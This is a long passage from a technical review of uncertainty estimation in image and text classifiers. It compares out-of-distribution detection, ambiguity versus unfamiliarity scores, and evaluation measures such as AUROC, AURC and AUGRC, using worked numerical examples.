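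A language test comes closer to using inputs that are unfamiliar but not hard. Li and colleagues trained a network on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, and tested it on SNLI, which has the same three labels but takes all its sentences from image captions. At the threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, between 95% and 96% of SNLI pairs also passed, so uncertainty did not distinguish the two sources. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of detection, but for a user who wants reliable labels, low uncertainty is appropriate if the network labels the SNLI pairs correctly.

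### Whether disagreement between models disappears

Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. It should be high where a model lacks knowledge, but it shrinks as training data grows. A Bayesian classifier trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs would become certain of its weights, and its versions would agree on every input, including photographs of aeroplanes, which would be as unfamiliar as before.

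The effect is easy to calculate for a single output. Suppose the aeroplane with the tail fin gets an average lead of 3.2 for "cat", and the variance v of that lead across plausible weights is inversely proportional to the square of the number of photographs divided by 1,000. With 100 photographs v is 100, with 1,000 it is 1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. A common approximation for the average confidence is

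1 / (1 + exp(−3.2 / √(1 + πv/8)))

which gives 62%, 94% and 96%. The classifier becomes more confident that the aeroplane is a cat by looking at more cats and dogs.

Li and colleagues took fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the plausible weights for that layer became more alike, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection worsened towards that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

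The argument is weaker for a whole network than for its last layer. Data can determine every weight of a linear layer on fixed features, but a deep network has many settings that classify cats and dogs equally well and treat aeroplanes differently, and more photographs of cats and dogs need not rule any of them out. This would explain why Mukhoti and colleagues' networks disagreed about clothing. The advantage of deep ensembles in Hofman and colleagues' *probly* benchmark suggests that disagreement is still informative after training on more than a million photographs. But disagreement isn't guaranteed for a particular unseen object, because all the members may have learned the same pointed shape.

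### Distance in feature space

Mahalanobis distance depends on the features the network has learned rather than on the softmax. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The dogs' features were almost the same as those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance barely separated dogs from the known classes, with an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error in detecting OOD inputs was due to missing features in networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet features from OOD features, using examples of both, although a real detector would not have the OOD examples. Even this classifier made errors on difficult OOD sets. They call its error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features and earlier layers may retain details that the last one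 discards.

Irrelevant features were a second source of error. When Li and colleagues measured distance only along the most useful directions in feature space, chosen with knowledge of the OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and wildlife, so one cannot choose the right directions without knowing which kinds of OOD images will appear.

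A better model of the training data does not solve this. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar density flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.855. The best score is the number itself, which reaches 0.921, because the ratio of OOD density to familiar density rises steadily as the number increases. The density model does worse because it also flags numbers near −2, although OOD inputs are hardly ever negative. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict on ImageNet. When they gradually replaced the fitted covariance of the features with an identity matrix, the model fit ImageNet less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

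### Larger networks and pretraining

Larger networks with more varied training detect OOD images better. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold by a standard ResNet-50 and by the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2.

| OOD set and score | ResNet-50 | Large DINOv2 network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence | 77% | 56% |
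| ImageNet-OOD, largest raw score | 80% | 45% |
| Textures, softmax confidence | 66% | 48% |
| Textures, largest raw score | 54% | 34% |

Li and colleagues stress that even the large network had an error of over 5 AUROC points on ImageNet-OOD that they attribute to indistinguishable features, and that the best practical score was still well below that of the classifier trained on examples of both kinds. They acknowledge that extensive pretraining generally helps, and the improvements in the table are substantial.

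Part of the gain may come from the networks having already seen the "unseen" classes in pretraining. In a comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues found a jump in detection of ImageNet-OOD among those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs. After the final training on ImageNet, these networks had no output for the extra classes, but they had already learned features for them. This would still benefit a hospital or a car maker, provided the pretraining covered the kind of object that later turns up.

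Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and taught it to spread its probability evenly across the classes on a separate set of outlier photographs. This improved detection on most sets of unseen classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a covariate shift, such as corrupted photographs. Classifiers are usually trained to give the same answer to a cat and a blurred cat, which is harder for a network that becomes unsure whenever an image looks unusual.

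### When the distinction matters to a user

A user who only wants to avoid wrong predictions can reasonably object that Li and colleagues set the wrong task. Every prediction on an unseen class is wrong, so high uncertainty is exactly what such a user wants, and some benchmarks accordingly score errors and unseen classes together. Let u be the probability that the input belongs to an unseen class, and c the probability that the prediction is right if it does not. The probability of an error is

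u + (1 − u)(1 − c)

An ambiguous photograph with u = 0.1 and c = 0.6 has an error probability of 0.46, and a clear-looking one with u = 0.4 and c = 0.95 has an error probability of 0.43. Both deserve review, and it does not matter that a single score doesn't show why. Paplhám and colleagues likewise note that the density ratio is no longer the best score when a task combines detection with classification.

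This reply is a better answer to the AUROC of 0.6 than to the 66.5%. Someone who wants to avoid errors can accept similar scores for ambiguous and unseen objects, but not low uncertainty on the aeroplane with the tail fin. The formula also needs u, which a network cannot estimate from features it never learned. The reason for the uncertainty also matters when it determines what to do next. For example, a second opinion may settle an ambiguous lesion, while a diagnosis missing from the training data calls for a new class.

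Some published results are also more favourable to uncertainty scores. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) used the mutual information of networks trained on ImageNet to detect images from four other collections. They obtained several versions of each network with Monte Carlo dropout or a Laplace approximation.

| OOD set | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, Laplace |
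|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O (photographs of unseen classes) | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.809 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.876 | 0.935 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.969 | 0.994 |

These figures show that such scores can detect OOD images, but the higher figures come from the easier sets. Images in CIFAR-100 and SVHN are only 32 pixels wide, and their low resolution may make them easy to detect. CIFAR-100 also shares some classes with ImageNet, such as porcupine, so not all of its images are of unseen classes. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier cite Li and colleagues and caution that their own result may depend on the kind of shift.

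Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies to Li and colleagues more directly, with a failure that could be fixed. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, on memos that were supposed to be OOD. The network had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911, and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937.

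The flaw does not explain Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and OOD datasets for signs of it and found them in only one pair, which was probably just very hard. After the correction, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds still did better than any detector trained without such examples, with an AUROC of 0.985 on memos. Balachandran considers this gap an instance of the one Li and colleagues describe, but on memos it is small enough for an ordinary distance score to be useful.

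### Attempts to give ambiguity and unfamiliarity separate scores

*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) had already described the same confusion in networks designed to avoid it. These networks output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities and are trained to make it concentrated for familiar inputs and spread out for out-of-distribution ones. But familiar inputs with several plausible classes also got spread-out distributions.

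Nandy and colleagues' solution uses the overall level of the raw scores, as energy does. They train networks to produce high raw scores on familiar inputs and low ones on OOD inputs, so that an ambiguous photograph can get an uncertain prediction without being mistaken for an unfamiliar one. The method improved OOD detection in their tests, but it requires OOD examples for training, and Li and colleagues' objection about choosing outliers also applies.

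Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether existing methods separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, using a benchmark of 13 tasks, each run on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No method that splits its uncertainty in two gave one score for ambiguity and an independent one for unfamiliarity. On ImageNet, average entropy, which is meant to measure ambiguity, correlated strongly with mutual information, which is meant to measure unfamiliarity, with correlations reaching 0.99. A different mathematical split did no better.

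The softmax function partly explains this. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and the first class's lead over the second in raw score is always 2 higher in one member than in the other. Near the decision boundary, with leads of 1 and −1, the mutual information is 0.111 nats. Far from the boundary, with leads of 5 and 3, it is 0.009 nats. The same disagreement in raw scores therefore produces about twelve times as much mutual information when the input is ambiguous.

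The tasks themselves also favoured different methods. The table gives the correlation between methods' results on pairs of tasks on ImageNet.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Finding errors and following human disagreement | 0.76 |
| Following human disagreement and detecting corruption | 0.21 |
| Finding errors and detecting corruption | −0.25 |

Methods that were good at finding errors were usually also good at following human disagreement, but not at detecting corruption. The benchmark does not include unseen classes. Its unfamiliar photographs are corrupted ones, and the corruption was strong enough to lower accuracy by 27%, so they were also harder. Results on CIFAR-10 were a poor guide to ImageNet, because the methods ranked quite differently on the two datasets in nine of the 13 tasks.

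Paplhám and colleagues dispute that a high correlation between the two parts shows failure. They measure epistemic uncertainty against regret, which is how much a network's expected loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. If 80% of people call an image a cat and the network is 99% sure that it is one, the expected loss is

−0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01 = 0.93 nats

A perfect predictor would output (0.8, 0.2) and have a loss of 0.50, so the regret is 0.43. On CIFAR-10H, the true ambiguity of an image and the network's regret correlated at 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two would also be strongly correlated. This is a convincing reply for CIFAR-10, since most of the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found there were 0.88 or higher. It is less convincing for ImageNet, where they estimated that the data made a correlation of at most 0.45 unavoidable. They also found a correlation of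 only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance and a plain network's uncertainty.

Part of the 0.87 may come from how networks are trained. A network that learns from one label per image tends to be overconfident on ambiguous images, so its regret lies there. Paplhám and colleagues also trained networks on the annotators' votes for eight other image datasets with repeated labels. The median share of the loss that was regret fell from 59% to 37%, and regret followed total loss less closely. Current methods gain little from separating the estimates, even where it should help. On the two datasets where regret and total loss clearly differed, combining a method's separate estimates brought the result only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible than using one estimate alone.

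The same study confirms that success at OOD detection is a weak predictor of success in other uses. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H by how well their epistemic scores identified regret. That ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking for detecting similar unseen classes and 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very different images, but 0.96 with the ranking for selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure.

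Hofman and colleagues (2025) show that selective prediction also needs a different measure. The best way to keep errors low is to reject the inputs with the highest expected loss first. If the loss counts errors, these are the inputs with the lowest softmax confidence. With a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts the type of forest cover on land, the average error rate over all rejection levels was 0.204 with this rule and 0.276 with mutual information, the worst of the nine measures tested. Mutual information did best in OOD detection, but they compared it there only with other measures of disagreement, so the result does not show that it beats predictive entropy.

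Recent attempts to separate the scores have partly succeeded. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds a third source of uncertainty, missing information, which it creates by masking parts of a photograph. It tested its epistemic score on 499 ImageNet photographs and 499 images from ImageNet-R, which shows the same classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. The score kept its ability to detect the renditions in two of three cases and was no better than the other scores in the third. Because the classes are the same, the test covers covariate shift, not unseen classes.

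*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* reports a correlation of 0.048 between its two scores, over 21,324 objects that a network detected in video. A low correlation does not show that either score measures what it is meant to, because two random numbers would also have one. These detections also do not include ambiguous class labels. Multi-label photographs and ImageNet-OOD would provide a stricter test. The ambiguity score should separate multi-label photographs from single-label ones, and the unfamiliarity score should separate ImageNet-OOD from both.

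## What comparing correct with incorrect predictions can establish

Few datasets include experts' doubts, repeated annotations or several valid labels, but any labelled test set allows a simpler experiment. A researcher sorts a classifier's predictions into right and wrong, and checks whether the wrong ones have higher uncertainty. If they do, this can look like evidence that uncertainty follows difficulty, because hard inputs cause more errors.

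Hendrycks and Gimpel ran this test on softmax confidence and also tested out-of-distribution detection, a term that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining. The table gives the AUROC on both tests for six of their classifiers.

| Classifier's task | Error rate | AUROC for errors | Average confidence when wrong | OOD inputs | AUROC for OOD inputs |
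|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% | Typed characters | 0.85 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% | Scenes | 0.95 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% | Scenes | 0.91 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% | Product reviews | 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.89 | 53% | Posts on 5 other topics | 0.75 |
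| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 71% | Weblogs | 0.61 |

Softmax confidence detected both errors and OOD inputs better than chance in every test, but how well it detected one was a poor guide to how well it detected the other. The film review classifier had the lowest AUROC for errors but one of the highest for OOD inputs, while the part-of-speech classifier's confidence was excellent for detecting errors and weak for detecting weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are close in style to newspaper text, so failing to detect them may do little harm.

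They take the high confidence on wrong predictions as a sign that softmax probabilities are misleading on their own. These averages don't prove that, though it may be true. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network is 86% confident about 12% of the digits and certain of the rest. It misclassifies 1.7% of all digits, and its average confidence when wrong is 86%, as in the table. Averaging only over the errors leaves out the correct predictions that justified this confidence, as with the filtered photographs in ImageNet-A.

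A high AUROC can also come with many false alarms. With a 5% error rate and an AUROC of about 0.93, a threshold might flag 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions. In 1,000 predictions, it would flag 40 errors and 95 correct predictions, so only about 30% of the flagged predictions would be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what fraction of flagged predictions are errors. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random flagging.

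### Crossing errors with difficulty

Suppose a classifier's average uncertainty is 0.20 on inputs it gets right and 0.60 on inputs it gets wrong, both on an ordinary test set and on a harder one. If it is right on 90% of the ordinary set, its average uncertainty there is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24

If it is right on 70% of the harder set, the average there is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32

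The classifier looks more uncertain on the harder set only because it makes more errors there. When it gets a hard input right, it is no more uncertain on average than when it gets an easy one right.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose 1,000 easy inputs all have an uncertainty of 0.1 and an error rate of 2%, and 1,000 hard inputs all have an uncertainty of 0.5 and an error rate of 40%. This gives 420 errors, 400 of them on hard inputs, and 1,580 correct predictions, 980 of them on easy inputs. Of the 663,600 ways to pair an error with a correct prediction, the error has the higher uncertainty in 400 × 980 = 392,000, and the two tie in 20 × 980 + 400 × 600 = 259,600. The AUROC is therefore

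(392,000 + 259,600 / 2) / 663,600 = 0.79

Within each level of difficulty, easy or hard, every pair of a correct and an incorrect prediction ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score identifies hard inputs perfectly but contains no other information about which predictions are wrong.

| Average uncertainty | Easy, correct | Easy, wrong | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that follows only errors | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
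| Score that follows only difficulty | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With either score, average uncertainty is higher for errors than for correct predictions, and higher for harder inputs than for easier ones. Telling the scores apart requires all four averages, for correct and incorrect predictions on both easier and harder inputs.

Someone who only wants to pass doubtful cases to a person does not need to know whether the score follows difficulty or unfamiliarity. With the score that follows only difficulty, sending the 1,000 hard inputs to a person would leave 20 errors among the automatic predictions instead of 420. An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the score ranks errors above correct predictions often enough for deferral to help, as it did for the skin lesions, but it does not show why the classifier is uncertain about some inputs.

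The AUROC of 0.79 also depends on the mix of inputs. If 1,900 of the 2,000 inputs were hard, the same score would have an AUROC of only 0.54. Uncertainty can therefore follow difficulty very well and still have a low AUROC on a test set of almost entirely hard inputs. If luck alone determines which hard inputs the classifier gets right, no other score could do better.

The same arithmetic can test whether errors alone explain a rise in uncertainty on a harder set of real images. In Şimşek, Hall and Sagun's experiment, average entropy was 0.357 nats on CIFAR-10 and 0.550 on the re-collected CIFAR-10.1, while accuracy fell from 83% to 71%. If the 12 points of extra errors explained the whole 0.193-nat rise, wrong predictions would need 1.6 nats more entropy than correct ones. The average wrong prediction would then have about 1.69 nats, more than the entropy of an even split between five classes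 (1.61). This seems implausibly high, so the networks were probably less sure of even their correct predictions on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. The estimate is rough because Şimşek and colleagues averaged entropy over all of training but measured accuracy at the end.

### Lucky guesses, wrong labels and rare classes

An error is a noisy sign of difficulty. Suppose 100 of 1,000 handwritten digits could equally well be a 4 or a 9, and the other 900 are clear. A good classifier gets about half of the ambiguous digits right by luck, so about 50 of them count as correct predictions. As a result, even an uncertainty score that is high on every ambiguous digit and low on every clear one has an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting errors, rather than 1.

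Wrong labels lower the AUROC more. If 1% of the clear digits have the wrong recorded label, a classifier that reads those 9 digits correctly is marked as making 9 confident errors. The AUROC falls to 0.90, even though the score still separates the ambiguous digits from the clear ones perfectly.

Classifiers can also get easy inputs wrong because their training data contained few similar examples. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 after removing 98% of the birds and cats. These classifiers recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, although the birds in the test photographs were no harder to see than before. Yet 82% of small changes to images of those two classes, such as a slight rotation or blur, left the answer the same. Correcting the classifiers' outputs for the changed class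 proportions removed most of the gap between how stable the answers were and how often they were right, so a learned bias towards the more common classes caused much of the problem.

### Comparing scores whose classifiers make different errors

Misclassification detection becomes less reliable when researchers use it to rank methods, because some methods change the classifier as well as the uncertainty score. For example, a classifier might make 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, with an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting them. A second classifier might make the same 50 errors plus 50 more that each have lower confidence than any of its correct predictions. Its AUROC would be higher, at about 0.93, only because it makes these additional errors and they are easy to detect.

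Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make this objection to AUROC as part of a wider complaint. Research on misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty often has the same stated purpose of stopping classifiers from failing silently. But each field uses its own measures and usually omits the others' methods. OOD detection even tests scores against a different target, the origin of the input. If a classifier of apes and bears correctly labels an ape of a kind missing from its training data, an OOD test may still count rejecting the image as correct.

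They propose testing all these methods under many kinds of shift and judging them by AURC, which accounts for both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its errors. Their benchmark uses six datasets: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, medical images of tissue, ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. The shifts include subclasses missing from training, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and unseen classes. They tested 12 scores with convolutional networks and nine with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

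The table compares two scores for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Lower scores are better. Figures in different rows are not comparable, because the classifier's error rate differs between rows.

| Test images | AURC, softmax confidence | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Subclasses missing from training | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
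| Unseen classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Unseen classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Softmax confidence ranked errors better than Mahalanobis distance whenever the correct answer was among the known classes, but Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of unseen classes. Across the whole benchmark, softmax confidence (from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes) was the best or nearly the best score on ordinary test sets and under every shift except unseen classes. No published alternative beat it consistently. This fits the idea that softmax confidence mostly reflects how hard it is to choose between known classes. However, the benchmark does not test that idea directly, because errors under these shifts can come from difficulty or unfamiliarity.

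The ranking of two methods can depend on the measure. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true class, had a higher AUROC for errors than softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and a very small lead on CIFAR-10.

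Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether the two parts of predictive entropy behave as expected. Average entropy, which represents ambiguity, was generally better than mutual information at ranking errors on ordinary test sets. Mutual information was not better under shifts, although it was expected to be because the networks lack knowledge there.

In other comparisons, rounding may have made softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which is too few to distinguish a probability extremely close to 1 from 1. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, about 82% of predictions had their confidence rounded up to exactly 1, so they could not be ranked against each other. Storing the values with 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95, with no change to the network.

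Medical images gave a similar result. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six datasets and found none that consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting errors. Scores that were better at OOD detection, or better calibrated, were not necessarily better at detecting errors. A high AUROC for errors also does not imply good calibration.

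### How much a confident error should count

Several of the researchers behind the benchmark later criticised AURC, the measure they had recommended. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. If the most confident prediction is wrong and the next two are correct, the risk-coverage curve starts at an error rate of 100% and falls to 50% and then 33%, so a single error dominates the beginning of the curve.

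Ten predictions with two errors are enough to see the effect. Rank 1 is the most confident prediction.

| Ranks of the two errors | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Accuracy and AUROC are the same in both rows, yet AURC is twice as high in the first. The last column is the alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, not just the accepted ones, so each error counts in proportion to its rank. For large test sets it has a simple formula:

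AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

where acc is the classifier's accuracy. This is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only the more confident one is. It also settles the comparison between the classifier with 50 errors and the one with 100. Their AUGRC is 0.008 and 0.012, so the more accurate classifier wins despite its lower AUROC.

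The choice of measure changes published rankings. When Traub and colleagues recomputed the benchmark of 13 scores with a different measure, the three best scores changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked the predictive entropy of a dropout network above a rival method that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors. A handful of very confident errors, out of the rival's 446, determined this result. The researchers found that the most confident errors of both methods came from highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs, so AURC had partly ranked the methods by how they treated faulty labels.

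AURC can be appropriate for some purposes. A hospital that would automate only the clearest tenth of its cases, for example, should care a great deal about an error at rank 1. But the error rate at 10% coverage would be more useful to that hospital than any average over all thresholds, and Traub and colleagues recommend restricting the area to the relevant range when it is known.

### Newer rivals to softmax confidence

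Evidence beyond AURC also supports softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh compared it with a consistency score, which measures whether a prediction stays the same after six small changes to the image. In 201 evaluations on undisturbed images, the consistency score was on average worse at detecting errors for every family of networks. For convolutional networks with fixed features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

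Feature distances did no better on ordinary images. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), scores based on confidence matched or beat scores that included a feature distance on every measure of ranking. They also did at least as well on a stricter practical test, which measures the share of images a classifier can keep with a statistical guarantee that its error rate stays below a limit. A combination of confidence, entropy and distance could not guarantee an error rate of 5% at all with 250 calibration images.

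Softmax confidence loses this advantage when something distorts the confidence itself. Kalita and Singh altered images to fool a network, changing no pixel by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Softmax confidence separated altered from clean images with an AUROC of 0.37, below chance, because the altered images tended to receive higher confidence. The consistency score reached 0.83. It also added information on images with artificial noise, but a detector trained on noisy images did not work on other kinds of shift.

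Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe a more general blind spot. A network's internal features for an image can vary in directions that hardly change its confidence, much as wings made no difference to the cat-and-dog classifier. They supplement softmax confidence with a measure of how typical an image is for its predicted class in those directions. Across five networks, the combined score matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift by a version of AURC, and in 379 by AUROC. These counts don't measure the size of the improvements, which were largest on natural shifts, including ImageNet-A and the renditions in ImageNet-R. Shin and Kim argue that earlier feature scores mostly failed to help because they measured how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects.

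No confidence score has clearly performed best in medical studies under realistic shifts. Kalita and Singh cite a large 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues in which none was best in all settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* compared a single network's softmax confidence with a deep ensemble's entropy, using the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

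| Endoscopy images | Single network, softmax confidence | Ensemble, predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Different image resolution | 0.779 | 0.786 |

The shift lowered both figures by about 0.21, while the choice of score changed them by less than 0.01. A good result on familiar images was therefore weak evidence of a good result on the new ones. Under the shift, softmax confidence separated errors from correct predictions slightly better than ensemble entropy did, although the ensemble had the better curve. An ensemble can have the better curve despite weaker separation if averaging several networks makes the predictions themselves more accurate.

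### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A classifier in use will receive both hard inputs and inputs from unseen classes, so some researchers test for both at once. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that a single score works poorly for this. They use one score to judge whether the input is familiar and another to judge whether to trust the predicted label, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both thresholds.

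They extend AURC to this setting and also define a measure called DS-F1, for "double scoring". Suppose a test set has 1,000 familiar inputs and 500 unfamiliar ones, and the system accepts 900 predictions: 750 correct ones, 60 errors on familiar inputs and 90 predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, 750/900 or 0.83. Recall is the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly, 750/1,000 or 0.75. The F1 score combines them:

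2 × 0.83 × 0.75 / (0.83 + 0.75) = 0.79

DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves.

Their example of why joint measures are needed compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100. One was trained on images with patches pasted in from other images. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network and better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at giving its errors higher uncertainty than its correct predictions. Separate tests therefore don't show which network is more reliable. The ordinary network did better on both joint measures.

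In Li, Sha and colleagues' main experiments, two scores helped notably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. The scores therefore helped least with the unseen objects that a classifier is most likely to mistake for familiar ones.

Some of the advantage is also built into DS-F1. Setting one threshold low enough to accept everything turns the double system into a single one, so the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single threshold on the same test set. Someone using the system would have to choose both thresholds in advance, without the test labels, and would probably gain less. The result also depends on how many of the test inputs are unfamiliar. With 50 instead of 500, the same two thresholds would accept about 9 of them instead of 90, and the F1 score would rise to 0.82.

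A joint measure combines errors on hard inputs with predictions on unfamiliar ones, so it is less informative about the cause of the uncertainty than separate tests are.

### Comparing inputs of equal difficulty

To separate the effect of errors from that of difficulty, we need to compare correct and wrong predictions on equally hard inputs. Kalita and Singh did something similar with their consistency score. They sorted images into bins by margin, the lead in raw score of the predicted class over the runner-up. Within each bin, they tested whether wrong predictions moved further than correct ones when the image changed slightly. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. Predictions that move further are more often wrong, but almost entirely because they have small margins, which can be measured from a single pass through the network.

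However, the bins hold constant the network's own confidence rather than an outside measure of difficulty. They show that the consistency score adds little information beyond confidence, but they don't show whether confidence follows difficulty or something else.

Two of the medical studies came close to making the full comparison with a standard from outside the tested network. Heinlein and colleagues reported their algorithm's accuracy at each level of the doctors' confidence, and separately at each level of its own. Without collecting new data, they could also have tabulated the algorithm's confidence against the doctors' confidence, separately for correct and wrong diagnoses. Koole and colleagues graded skin lesions by how many other networks misclassified them, but averaged the entropy for each grade over correct and wrong predictions together.

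One could group the CIFAR-10H images by human entropy and average the network's uncertainty separately for its correct and wrong predictions in each group. If the network's uncertainty follows ambiguity, it should rise with human entropy even among the correct predictions. Those predictions are probably on the easier images in each group, so a small rise would be weaker evidence that uncertainty doesn't follow ambiguity than a large rise would be that it does. A good network makes only a few hundred errors on the 10,000 images, which would limit the comparison to a handful of groups. Wrong labels would affect the group with the lowest human entropy most, because real errors are rarest there.
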